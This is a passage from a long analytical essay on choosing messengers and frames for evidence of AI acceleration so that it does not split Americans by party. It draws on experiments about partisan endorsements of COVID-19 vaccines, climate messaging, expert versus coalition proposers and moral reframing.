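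The trial took place in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and the other near Atlanta. The researchers randomly chose which zip codes would receive the videos through Facebook, YouTube and banner advertisements for a month in 2019. People in those areas received about seven videos each on average. According to Grist, an advertising company used models to aim them at conservatives in the middle of the range of climate beliefs. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards. The Journalist's Resource reports the results for both parties:

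| Share agreeing after the campaign, without → with videos | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% → 40% | 87% → 93% | 54 → 53 |
| Humans cause it | 19% → 29% | 76% → 85% | 57 → 56 |

On a third question, whether global warming will harm future generations, agreement among Republicans was 41% with the videos and 25% without. These shifts are much larger than a consensus message produces in an online survey, though each group contained only about 270 Republicans. The Republican increases have a margin of error of about 8 points by a simple calculation that treats people as individually assigned, although the researchers assigned areas. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted, and The Journalist's Resource notes that heavily Republican districts might respond differently.

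Many people cite this trial as evidence that trusted messengers can reach the other side, which is a fair reading of the Republican results. But Democrats moved nearly as far, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 10 points, so the gap may have narrowed or widened modestly.

The result among Democrats also raises doubts about why the videos worked. The trial compared people who received the videos with people who didn't, and no group heard the same facts from a liberal or unknown speaker. If the speakers' conservative identity explained the whole effect, we might expect Democrats to have moved much less than Republicans. Seven exposures to clear information may account for part of the change in both parties.

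### When the gap closes and when it only moves

Democrats start higher than Republicans on the questions in the table, so the gap can narrow because Democrats drop. If they drop far enough, Republicans end up higher.

Wallace and Wegener's experiment shows how a narrowing gap between the parties can mislead. In March 2021 they recruited Democrats and Republicans, kept 500 for analysis, and asked them to imagine a vaccine endorsement by Trump, Obama or Fauci, or no endorsement. Obama's endorsement made little difference compared with none. Trump's raised the likelihood of vaccination among Republicans but lowered it among Democrats, so part of the narrowing came from the drop among Democrats.

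The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of the gap between a Democrat and a Republican who are one standard deviation either side of the average on the party scale. After Obama's endorsement, the Democrat was about 4 points above the Republican on a nine-point scale of how likely they were to get vaccinated. After Trump's, the difference was about 2 points, but half of that narrowing came from Democrats becoming less willing to get vaccinated. A health official who looked only at the gap would therefore call this a success, even though there was almost no gain in likely vaccinations.

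Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, tested endorsements earlier, in October 2020, before vaccines were available. They asked 14,946 adults how likely they would be to take a free, safe and effective vaccine that had gone through fast-track approval, and varied who endorsed it. Without an endorsement, about two-thirds said they were likely to take it. Trump's endorsement cut that share by 9 points on average. Willingness rose among strong Republicans but fell among Democrats and independents who leaned Democratic. Some Democrats went from being more willing than Republicans to being less willing, as the crossing lines on the researchers' chart show.

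President Trump was campaigning for re-election at the time, and Democrats may have suspected him of rushing the vaccine to win votes. They could have taken his endorsement as information about the vaccine as well as about his party. The researchers did not preregister their analyses, and they measured only intentions. Still, the sample was large and the 9-point fall was well outside the margin of error.

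*How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020) reports a similar instability over time. In five surveys of about 1,000 people each between April and December 2020, intentions to get vaccinated shifted as Republican and Democratic leaders disagreed. Surveys taken at different times can't show that the leaders caused the shifts, but the experiment shows that they could have.

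The results were different in spring 2021, when Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. No endorsement helped on average. Biden's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points and Obama's by about 11, and the drops were only slightly smaller among Democrats. These Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or may have wondered why a vaccine needed so much promotion.

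These results may not contradict those of Pink and colleagues, who found that Trump's endorsement helped among Republicans at about the same time. Baxter-King and colleagues spread their sample over nine groups, so their estimates have margins of error of about 7 points, and an effect of 3 points among Republicans would have been too small for them to detect.

The effect of a leader's endorsement seems to depend heavily on whether members of the other party are still deciding. When Larsen and colleagues ran their advertisement, 27% of American adults were unvaccinated, and Republicans made up 60% of that group. Most Democrats had already been vaccinated, so an endorsement by Trump could not reverse their decision. In October 2020, every Democrat still had that decision to make. A leader's endorsement is therefore most likely to close a gap between the parties when the other party has already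 acted or holds its view firmly, and when mostly his own followers hear him. It is most likely to open or reverse a gap when both parties are still deciding.

### Conversations that break party expectations

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested surprise more directly in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* by varying a speaker's party and opinion separately. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their view of it, and discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

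The study measured how much more warmly participants felt toward their own party than toward the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap was 47.5 points before the conversation. Compared with participants whose chatbot was from their own party and agreed with them, the gap fell by 5.3 points among those whose chatbot was from the other party and agreed, and by 3.1 points among those whose chatbot was from their own party and disagreed. Participants in both of these groups also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue.

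In the trial by Kim and colleagues, participants' opinions didn't become measurably more moderate or more extreme. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure the partisan gap in beliefs, so a drop in hostility between the parties there doesn't imply that they would agree more about evidence.

People who talked to someone from the other party who agreed with them felt warmer toward that party. People who talked to someone from their own party who disagreed with them mostly felt colder toward their own party and saw it as further from their own views. They were also the least satisfied with the conversation. A Republican who hears another Republican say something unwelcome may therefore conclude that the speaker, or the party, has drifted away from him. Among Republicans, talking to a fellow Republican who disagreed had no statistically significant effects on either measure of polarization, though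 the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance.

When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was about 4 points further from their own position on a 100-point scale.

Vaccination is a poor guide to how long a message's effect lasts, because people who get vaccinated stay vaccinated even if their enthusiasm fades. Believing that AI progress is speeding up involves no similar one-time act. The effect of a single conversation or video from a speaker on the audience's own side would probably fade, as these effects did, so a communicator would need several speakers over months.

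### Choosing speakers for evidence about AI

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the parties still differed by only 5 to 11 points on AI risk, and many people held their opinions loosely. That is much closer to opinion on the COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020 than to opinion a year later. Most of the trials in which leaders from the audience's own side helped took place after the parties had divided on the issue.

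An endorsement from a party leader could widen the partisan gap and lower average belief. In the UMass poll of April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Suppose a prominent Republican leader endorses new evidence of AI acceleration, and agreement then rises by 4 points among Republicans and falls by 12 among Democrats. These changes are invented, but their directions match October 2020. Agreement would then be 57% among Republicans and 48% among Democrats, so the 7-point gap would become a 9-point gap in the other direction, and average agreement would fall. A Democratic leader could have the reverse effect, since Republicans in Merkley and Stecula's experiment doubted climate science more after reading that Democrats endorsed it.

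Party leaders will talk about AI whether or not scientists ask them to. Scientists can still decline to announce their findings alongside a party leader, appear at a party's event, or give one party's leaders an early copy that the other party doesn't get.

Speakers from the audience's own side who hold no political office are a safer choice, especially those the other side has no reason to dislike. A retired officer, a pastor or the owner of a local software company might suit Republicans who doubt the evidence, and a union official or community organizer might suit doubtful Democrats. None of them should vouch for company figures they can't check. It helps if they know something first-hand, such as how much of their own firm's programming AI now does. They should describe the wider evidence, including its weaknesses, in the same words a neutral source would use.

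Using a counter-stereotypical speaker on AI carries a risk that climate communicators don't face. People already know which party is expected to doubt climate science, so a Republican who accepts it is a surprise. Few people have such expectations about AI acceleration yet. Readers of a headline like "Even this Republican believes AI is speeding up" would infer that Republicans normally don't, and some Republicans would start to doubt it themselves. It is better to introduce the speaker by occupation or experience and let the audience recognize the speaker as one of their own.

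Surprise can still help if it doesn't involve party. People expect an AI company to boast about what its systems can do, so a researcher there who thinks the company's figure is too high is speaking against her employer's apparent interest. An AI investor who says the pace worries him is also speaking against his apparent interest. A long-standing sceptic of AI forecasts is surprising in the other direction if he accepts one particular measurement while rejecting the predictions people attach to it. Speakers like these are useful for both parties, and nobody has to mention a party to explain why they are surprising.

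The audience should be people whose beliefs lag behind the evidence on a question of fact, such as whether AI does more AI research than it did a year ago. Republicans who merely oppose regulation don't need a special messenger, because they may already accept the evidence. Grist's account of the climate videos suggests concentrating on people who are neither convinced nor firmly opposed. Local radio, church networks and trade associations reach particular groups more reliably than national television. Some messages will reach the other party anyway, as the climate videos reached Democrats. That did no harm with Inglis and Hayhoe, but it could with a speaker whom Democrats strongly dislike.

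A party leader is worth considering as a messenger once repeated polls show that his party is falling behind the other in accepting the facts and that the other party's view has settled. He would do best to speak only about the evidence, in outlets used mainly by his own followers. A Republican leader who opposes slowing AI down could still say that the companies' measurements deserve attention, which would separate belief in the evidence from support for a slowdown. This would be harder for a leader who has already called the evidence a hoax, though his change of mind would surprise people more.

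A leader who helps deliver a message may later contradict it. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts*, a review of research on vaccine attitudes, describes an experiment from after the 2016 election in which some participants read Trump's old tweets against vaccines and others read his tweets about golf. The vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines. Four years later, his recommendation of a COVID-19 vaccine probably nudged some of the same voters the other way. People who accept evidence of AI acceleration because a leader told them to could reject it just as quickly if he changed his position, even if the evidence stayed the same.

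## Nonpartisan experts and coalitions from both sides

Communicators can avoid relying on one party's leaders by using nonpartisan speakers, such as scientists, or by having politicians from rival parties speak together. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues compared both options with politicians from a single party in seven countries.

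### The same plan from four proposers

In August 2020 the team surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read one of two COVID-19 plans, both with social distancing and lockdowns. One put public health first, with stricter rules and an 18-month lockdown, while the other put economic recovery first, with fewer rules and a six-month lockdown.

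The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of the two, or nonpartisan experts, including the World Health Organization. In most countries they named real politicians. In Sweden, according to Linköping University (2022), participants saw the plan attributed to the prime minister, the leader of the opposition or the Public Health Agency. Participants then rated their support from −3 to +3.

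| Who proposed the plan | Support among liberals | Support among conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politicians | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.39, liberals higher |
| Conservative politicians | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.27, conservatives higher |
| Experts or a coalition | about 1.1 | about 0.9 | about 0.2, liberals higher |

The last row is a rough estimate from each side's average over the whole experiment, and it assumes four groups of equal size. On that estimate, the gap under a neutral proposer was half as wide as under liberal politicians, but only a little narrower than under conservative politicians. The gap was about 0.1 points wider under experts than under a coalition, a difference that chance could explain.

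Flores and colleagues base their claim that experts and coalitions "depolarize" mainly on average support, which was 0.96 when the plan came from experts or a coalition and 0.78 when it came from one side's politicians. The difference is 3% of the scale's length. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives a standardized effect of about 0.13, close to the effect of consensus messages on belief in climate change.

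The gain came from people who would otherwise have seen a plan from the other side's politicians. Among liberals and conservatives together, average support was 1.00 for plans from their own side, 0.99 for plans from experts, 0.93 for plans from a coalition and 0.66 for plans from the opposing side. Experts did no better than a person's own politicians, but in an audience from both parties, either party's politicians would be the opposing side for some people. The experiment had no group that read the plan without a proposer, so we can't tell whether naming experts increased support.

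The effect of party labels varied by country. On average, the gap between conservatives and liberals shifted by 0.63 points when the proposers changed from liberal to conservative politicians. The shift was 1.13 points in Sweden and 0.04 in the United Kingdom, while the shift in the United States did not differ significantly from the average.

In the seven-country results, support averaged 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic plan, a difference of 0.77 points. Changing the party behind a plan changed either side's support by less than 0.4 points. These results don't support the claim by Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, in UC Santa Barbara's *The Politics of COVID* that people are much more swayed by whom a policy represents than by what it is.

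### Vaccines at election time

His description fits the follow-up experiment better. Between 30 October and 15 November 2020, the researchers surveyed 2,463 of the American participants again. Each read one of two policies for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. One let the United States vaccinate its own people before sending doses abroad, and the other gave countries doses in proportion to their population until each had protected 20% of its people. The survey attributed the policy to Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers, Donald Trump and Republican policymakers, a bipartisan coalition, or experts.

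Democrats' average support was 1.13 for policies from Biden's side and −0.15 for policies from Trump's. Republicans' was 1.36 for policies from Trump's side and −0.05 for policies from Biden's. Depending only on the label, Democrats' support was 1.18 points higher than Republicans' or 1.51 points lower. Policies from experts or a coalition averaged 0.96, compared with 0.49 for policies from one party. Across all proposers, the parties' average support was almost the same, which implies a gap of only 0.1 or 0.2 points for experts and the coalition combined. The gap may have been larger for each separately, because higher support among Democrats for experts' policies could have offset higher support among Republicans for the coalition's.

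This is the study's best evidence that a neutral proposer can keep the parties together. The surveys took place just before and after a presidential election between the two named politicians, so party labels probably mattered more than usual, leaving a neutral proposer more division to prevent.

Flores and colleagues think the labels affect support for a plan through people's feelings about its proposers. Before showing any plan, they asked participants how much they trusted and liked each group and how warmly they felt towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, people in the seven countries gave the opposing side's politicians an average of −1.76, their own side's 0.65, and experts 1.15. Each extra point of good feeling towards the proposer was associated with about 0.2 points more support for the plan. This is only a correlation, and asking people about politicians they dislike may have made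 them more sensitive to the labels that followed. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but point out that American experiments without such questions found effects of a similar size.

### From support for a policy to belief in evidence

These experiments measured support for policies, whereas communicators want people to judge a factual claim about AI acceleration. A person can support a lockdown because she trusts whoever proposed it and have no view about how dangerous the virus is. Consensus messages about climate change are a closer comparison, but they did not narrow the partisan gap.

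These findings are compatible if neutral sources prevent division better than they repair it. The COVID-19 experiments compared experts with party labels, which divided people immediately. By the time of the climate trials, Americans had heard about climate change from politicians for two decades, and one sentence about scientists could not undo that. Flores and colleagues chose the pandemic partly because opinion about a new virus had not already polarized. Opinion on the facts of AI acceleration has not clearly polarized either, which makes a neutral source more promising for AI than it was for climate change.

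### Party labels on climate policy

Before the pandemic, some of the same researchers had studied party labels in climate policy. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports a 2014 experiment on a national panel of 1,056 Americans. Participants read about either a cap-and-trade system, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits, or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes. The researchers told some participants that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and told others the reverse.

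When Democrats proposed the policy, Democratic participants rated it 1.45 on a scale from −3 to +3 and Republicans rated it −0.07. When Republicans proposed it, Democrats rated it 0.85 and Republicans 0.67. The gap shrank from 1.52 points to 0.18, but average support across the two parties hardly changed, because Democrats' support fell by 0.60 while Republicans' rose by 0.74. The experiment had no neutral proposer, so it can't show whether scientists or a coalition would have kept the Democrats' support while gaining Republicans'.

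Party labels also matter in real campaigns. In *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018) studied a climate initiative on Washington State's 2016 ballot. They showed 504 prospective voters genuine endorsements from politicians of one party and opposition from politicians of the other. Democrats supported the initiative more than Republicans did either way, but the difference was larger when the endorsements came from Democrats. A further experiment tested the same idea on 1,178 people, with a plan fixed in advance. Belief in climate change did not weaken the effect of the labels, and people who knew more about the policy were more polarized.

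Party labels may work partly because people use them to infer what others on their side think, and people are bad at guessing this. In the 2014 experiment, participants expected the average Republican to rate a Democratic policy at −0.82, but the actual average was −0.07. They expected the average Democrat to rate a Republican policy at −0.05, but the actual average was 0.85. In the statistical analysis, participants' estimates of what fellow party members thought accounted for most of the label's effect on their own support.

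Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, gave Van Boven and colleagues an example of how such mistakes persist. After he spoke about climate change to a Republican conference in Utah, nobody asked a question. Several people agreed with him in private, so he thought the audience had been afraid of "a loudmouth in the crowd". A coalition with members from both parties could make private agreement like this visible. Journalists covering AI can help by reporting that the parties hold similar views on the risks, where polls show this, instead of looking for the question that divides them most.

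The best outcome is for party leaders not to divide at all. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) describes this happening in Canada's early response to COVID-19. It contrasts Canada with the United States, where politicians and the public both appeared polarized over how severe the pandemic was. The paper starts from earlier research which found that opinion on prominent issues tends to polarize unless political leaders agree. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaders, but it shows that early agreement between parties is possible.

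### Who counts as nonpartisan

A scientist who belongs to no party can still look partisan to an audience. A source is nonpartisan for practical purposes when most people in each party see it in this way:

- They think it is competent, meaning that it can know whether the claim is true.
- They think it is impartial, meaning that it would have published the opposite result if the evidence had pointed that way.
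- They don't associate it with a remedy that the parties are fighting over.

The experiments support the first two conditions better than the last. The experts in Flores and colleagues' study proposed lockdowns, one of the most disputed remedies of 2020, and still received as much support as people's own politicians. But each participant read only one proposal from them, while reputations form over years. Experts who keep recommending one side's policies may come to look like members of that side, and people will then be as suspicious of their evidence as they are of a party's.

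Doctors can pass these tests in one place and fail them in another. In the Czech trial described earlier, hearing how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines persuaded some people to get vaccinated. In the United States, unvaccinated Republicans lost confidence in their own doctors' advice on the vaccine during 2021. Doctors' own views may also follow party lines. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted what both critical care physicians and laypeople believed about a range of treatments, even after accounting for local politics and many other factors. The differences were related to which cable news channels people preferred, not to how much scientific research they had read. Qualifications alone therefore don't make a panel of experts impartial, and organizers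 who want an impartial panel should include people with different politics.

There is less evidence on clergy. In the trial of vaccine recommenders described earlier, the Pope did less well than Trump among the conservatives it tested. The Pope is a distant figure to most Protestants, so this result is little evidence of how well a pastor would do with his own congregation.

### Candidates for evidence about AI

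Several kinds of source could present evidence of AI acceleration, and they differ in what they can know and in the motives the public might suspect them of having.

| Source | What it can know | Interests the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Results of their own tests of AI models | They answer to the party in power |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Results of their own tests, with published methods | They need the companies' cooperation, and their work centres on AI's dangers |
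| Academic panels | All the public evidence, but little company data | Research grants, and members' stated views on regulation |
| Company scientists and executives | Internal data | Salaries, shares, and a reason to impress investors |
| Former employees | What they saw before they left | Shares they may still own, disputes with the company, new jobs in advocacy |
| Religious leaders | Little about the measurements | Their church's positions on other political questions |
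| Coalitions of opposed politicians | Only what others tell them | Votes, donors and their own AI policies |

The polls described earlier mainly asked people about their trust in the parties on AI, and many trusted neither. That is a reason for communicators to look beyond politicians, but it doesn't show which other source they should choose. To find out, pollsters would need to ask about each possible source by name and report the answers by party. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans trust one source, while 45% of each party trust another. The first has the higher average, but the second is the better choice for evidence that should not divide people.

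Government institutes have the authority to test models and no product to sell, but in the United States voters may judge them by who is president. Sweden's Public Health Agency, which Linköping University describes as an independent public authority, shows that a public body can do better, since neutral proposers had a larger advantage over party politicians in Sweden than in the seven countries on average. Alexandra Flores, quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder, advises keeping prominent politicians "out of the spotlight of crisis communication". For an AI institute, that would mean its scientists announce results without a minister or cabinet secretary beside them.

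Independent evaluators are probably the most impartial candidates, though few people outside the field are likely to have heard of them. METR can point to its 2025 study, which found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, a result an alarmist would not want. A communicator introducing METR could mention this in a sentence, along with how METR measures time horizons. The communicator should also say who pays for the work and which company gave access to the model, before a critic does.

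Academic panels are better at judging conflicting evidence than at producing new measurements. Their members can explain why a company's productivity figure might be too high, and they have less money at stake than the company does. A panel should publish its members' dissents. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee of Princeton University argue that COVID-19 experts spoke of consensus in public while privately admitting that the evidence was limited.

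Company scientists know the most about AI acceleration, but they also have the most to gain. A high figure for AI's share of research can make a company look valuable, and a warning about it can look like a request for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford, so audiences may distrust a company whatever its evidence shows. Its scientists are more useful supplying data that outsiders can check than telling the public what the data mean. Executives should play an even smaller part in the announcement, because the public associates them with the company's commercial and political interests.

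Former employees can describe how a company counts the work its AI systems do, which outsiders often can't learn any other way. But their knowledge goes out of date within months, and one person's account is easy to dismiss as a grudge. Several people who left different companies for different reasons would make a stronger case. They should say whether they still hold shares in their former companies.

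Religious leaders lack the expertise to judge the measurements, but many people trust them on what matters in life. A pastor could invite an independent evaluator to speak to the congregation and lead the discussion afterward himself, instead of vouching for the figures.

### Two kinds of coalition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The statement's supporters were unusually varied. Fortune (2025) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Futurism's *Steves Unite* adds the conservative talk radio host Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories also included Susan Rice, who was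 national security adviser under Obama, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures.

A coalition this broad makes it hard to call worry about AI a cause of the left or of the right. But its members agreed on a remedy. CyberScoop reports that the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, as saying that this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, though many readers will still take a prohibition to be a ban.

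Futurism reports a poll in which around 64% of people said nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable. The poll and the signatures both concern what should happen, not how fast people believe AI is progressing now. If the same coalition presented evidence of AI acceleration, opponents of a prohibition would have reason to suspect that it was doing so to support one.

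The coalition also draws from both parties, but only from people who want to restrict AI. People disagree about restriction within each party as well as between the parties. A Republican who wants rapid development may see Bannon as an opponent within the party, and Bannon's signature won't reassure that voter.

The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion is the work of a narrower coalition. Its 22 authors come from competing companies and universities, which reduces the suspicion that one company is promoting itself. Commercial rivals may still share an interest in people believing that AI is powerful, and almost any reader would see the authors as members of one profession. The paper is a stronger source than the Statement on Superintelligence about what the measurements show, but it does less to persuade Republicans or Democrats that people on their own side take the evidence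 seriously.

News coverage can make a broad coalition look narrow. An outlet with space for three names will choose those its readers recognize, so some audiences may hear about Bannon and others about Prince Harry. Organizers can reduce this by having two or three people from different sides make the announcement together and by quoting them in the same paragraph of the press release.

### A coalition that agrees only on the evidence

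A better coalition for presenting evidence of AI acceleration would be made up of people who agree about the measurements and openly disagree about what to do. Four politicians would be enough, if one Republican and one Democrat wanted limits on AI development and another Republican and Democrat opposed them. They might jointly state that AI systems now do a growing share of research at leading companies, that outsiders can't yet tell how much this speeds up progress, and that the four of them draw different policy conclusions from this. Voters then couldn't infer a party position or a preferred policy from the list of names.

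Such politicians would be hard to recruit. Van Boven and colleagues interviewed former members of Congress, who described pressure from primary voters and donors, and Inglis lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin after proposing a carbon tax and calling climate change real. Joining with colleagues from both parties spreads that risk, and signing a statement about measurements is a smaller commitment than supporting a tax. Politicians would also find it easier to sign now than after party leaders have taken positions on whether the evidence is real.

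Former officials are easier to recruit because they don't have to win elections, and they may reassure people that the subject isn't partisan. Most of the political figures named among the signatories of the 2025 statement were former officials. But the coalitions in the COVID-19 experiments were made up of politicians active in their parties at the time, so the results don't show that former officials would have the same effect.

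## Framing evidence to fit values and identity

Whoever announces evidence of AI acceleration has to decide how to explain why it matters. The same figure could appear in a warning about jobs, a briefing on national security or an appeal to parents. A frame is the set of values and consequences that a message links to the evidence. It can interest people who would ignore the figure alone, but it can also lead people to associate the evidence with the opposing party.

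Researchers have tried to help doubtful audiences accept evidence by arguing from values the audience already holds, by having people first reflect on their own worth, and by changing the proposed remedy. All three approaches assume that people sometimes resist a fact because accepting it would mean losing something. The experiments mostly measured attitudes or willingness to act, and few checked whether the parties' beliefs moved closer together.

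### Arguing from the audience's own values

Moral reframing draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns. American liberals rely mainly on preventing harm and fairness. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call the binding foundations because they hold groups together. A conservative might therefore be unmoved by an environmental appeal about harm without disputing its facts.

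In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that newspaper opinion pieces and public-service announcements about the environment appealed largely to harm and care. In their experiment, some people read about the damage humans do to nature, while others read a message based on purity, about how pollution contaminates nature. The difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared among people who read the purity message. In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues found that conservatives became more favourable to protecting the environment after seeing a message that combined purity with patriotism and respect for authority.

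These results made moral reframing popular, but the samples were small. Environmental attitudes also mix factual beliefs with values. A conservative who agrees that Americans should keep their rivers clean hasn't necessarily changed her mind about why the planet is warming. The technique is useful to a scientist with a new measurement only if it changes how people judge that measurement.

### Affirming the self first

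According to self-affirmation theory, evidence against a cherished belief threatens people's sense that they are sensible and decent, so they look for reasons to reject it. Thinking first about another source of self-respect, such as being a good parent, reduces their need to defend themselves, so they can judge the evidence more fairly.

In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele tested the effect of an affirming experience on people with firm views about capital punishment and abortion. Affirmed participants were more open to evidence against their view of capital punishment. On abortion, they were more critical of an advocate who argued for their own side. This is close to what a communicator of ambiguous evidence wants, because it helps people better judge arguments for and against their views instead of pushing them toward a conclusion.

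Later tests of self-affirmation on political facts have been disappointing. In 2019, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published three experiments on topics that partisans often got wrong, including insurgent attacks in Iraq, jobs under President Obama and global temperatures. Self-affirmation did not consistently make people more willing to accept unwelcome facts, but showing them the facts in a chart did reduce false beliefs. In 2022, several research teams, with Nyhan and Reifler among them, jointly published their separate tests of self-affirmation on political attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy theories. The teams used different exercises and outcomes, and they consistently found little effect.

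Even if the writing exercise worked reliably, it would be hard to use, because a newspaper can't ask readers to write about their values before reading an article on AI. The result about charts is more practical, but a chart of AI systems' test scores should show how uncertain each point is, because a steep line can convince people even when the underlying measure is poor.

### When people dislike the remedy

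Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay use the term "solution aversion" for the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes its remedy. In an experiment published in 2014, they showed people a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise this century, along with one of two policy responses. When the response was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as stated. When it was green technology and the free market, 55% did. Democrats' beliefs didn't differ between the two versions. The tendency isn't confined to conservatives, though. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

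Each experiment had fewer than 200 participants, with at most a few dozen Republicans in each version, so the true difference could be much smaller than 33 points. The explanation is also open to doubt. Republicans who read a text proposing regulation may assume that a Democrat wrote it and trust its facts less. They might also reasonably infer that people who want regulation have a motive to exaggerate the problem. Campbell and Kay's design can't separate dislike of the remedy from distrust of whoever seems to be proposing it, but in either case a communicator would leave the remedy out.

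In 2015 Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England evaluated the same scientific information about climate change after reading about different topics. Participants with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed less about whether the science was valid after reading about geoengineering, the use of large-scale technology to counteract warming. Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, contrary to the worry that a technological fix would make people complacent.

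Kahan and colleagues think mentioning geoengineering works by changing what climate science seems to stand for. Someone who admires industry and invention can accept that climate change is a problem without agreeing that industry is to blame. This suggests mentioning a range of remedies could do as much good as mentioning none. But this is a single experiment, and it doesn't show that people will accept evidence more readily whenever they are offered a remedy they like.

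### Seventeen climate messages compared

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on a much larger scale in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. A megastudy compares many messages with the same control group on the same outcomes. The team received 60 submissions of climate messages from researchers and practitioners, and a panel of experts ranked the candidates without knowing who had written them. The team then tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. Each message took about five minutes online, and the control group watched a video on tying knots.

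Afterwards, all participants could sign up for a newsletter, sign a petition, write to their representative in Congress or donate money the researchers supplied. They also rated their commitment to steps such as attending a march or flying less. The researchers combined the responses into separate indexes of public awareness, political and financial advocacy, and lifestyle changes. None of the indexes measures belief in the evidence, since people can accept that humans are warming the planet without ever writing a letter, or can donate for other reasons, such as a love of national parks.

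Feinberg and Willer wrote the moral reframing message with Kylie Fuller. It opened with America's "pure beauty and pristine nature" and had participants write about keeping these treasures pure. It then described polluted air in the Great Smoky Mountains and burning giant trees in Sequoia National Park, and asked people how disgusted they felt and how sinful it would be to lose such places. The message raised financial advocacy by 6 points on a 100-point scale (d = 0.21) and the average donation by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the largest effect of any message on each measure.

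Goldwert and colleagues stress that the purity message worked even among Republicans. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Danielle Goldwert calls this noteworthy because Republicans are so hard to engage on climate. But a message can work among Republicans without bringing them closer to Democrats. The results for each party in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *Supplementary Materials* show whether the gap narrowed. The table adds each message's effect to the control group's average, on scales from 0 to 100, so the rounded figures may be off by a point.

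| Message | Public awareness: Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Political advocacy: Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 44 | 34 | 10 | 57 | 41 | 16 |
| Purity of American nature | 50 | 39 | 11 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Patriotism | 48 | 32 | 16 | 60 | 41 | 19 |
| Bipartisan coalition | 50 | 31 | 19 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Three climate policies | 51 | 32 | 19 | 59 | 37 | 22 |

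The purity message moved both parties by similar amounts and left the gap between them about the same. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, it raised Democrats' financial advocacy scores by 6 points and Republicans' by 7. Moral reframing therefore persuaded both sides a little, roughly as consensus messages do for belief. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on a change in the public-awareness gap is about 6 points either way, so that gap may have narrowed modestly, but it did not disappear as the gap in the 2013 experiment did.

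Even the gain among Republicans is uncertain. The researchers tested 17 messages on four indexes among Republicans, for a total of 68 comparisons. Only three passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one of those was a decrease. The evidence for the purity message is stronger than that count suggests, because its estimated effect among Republicans was positive on all four indexes and it also did well in the whole sample. However, the four results are not independent, because the same people answered all four sets of questions.

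The patriotic message was another attempt to reach conservatives. It told participants that conserving the country's resources was patriotic and asked them to write about why. Overall, it increased the odds of writing to a representative more than any other message did, raising the share who wrote from 41% to about 47%. Among Republicans, though, it had no detectable effect on any of the four indexes. The gains on the public-awareness and political indexes came from Democrats.

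### A coalition and a list of policies

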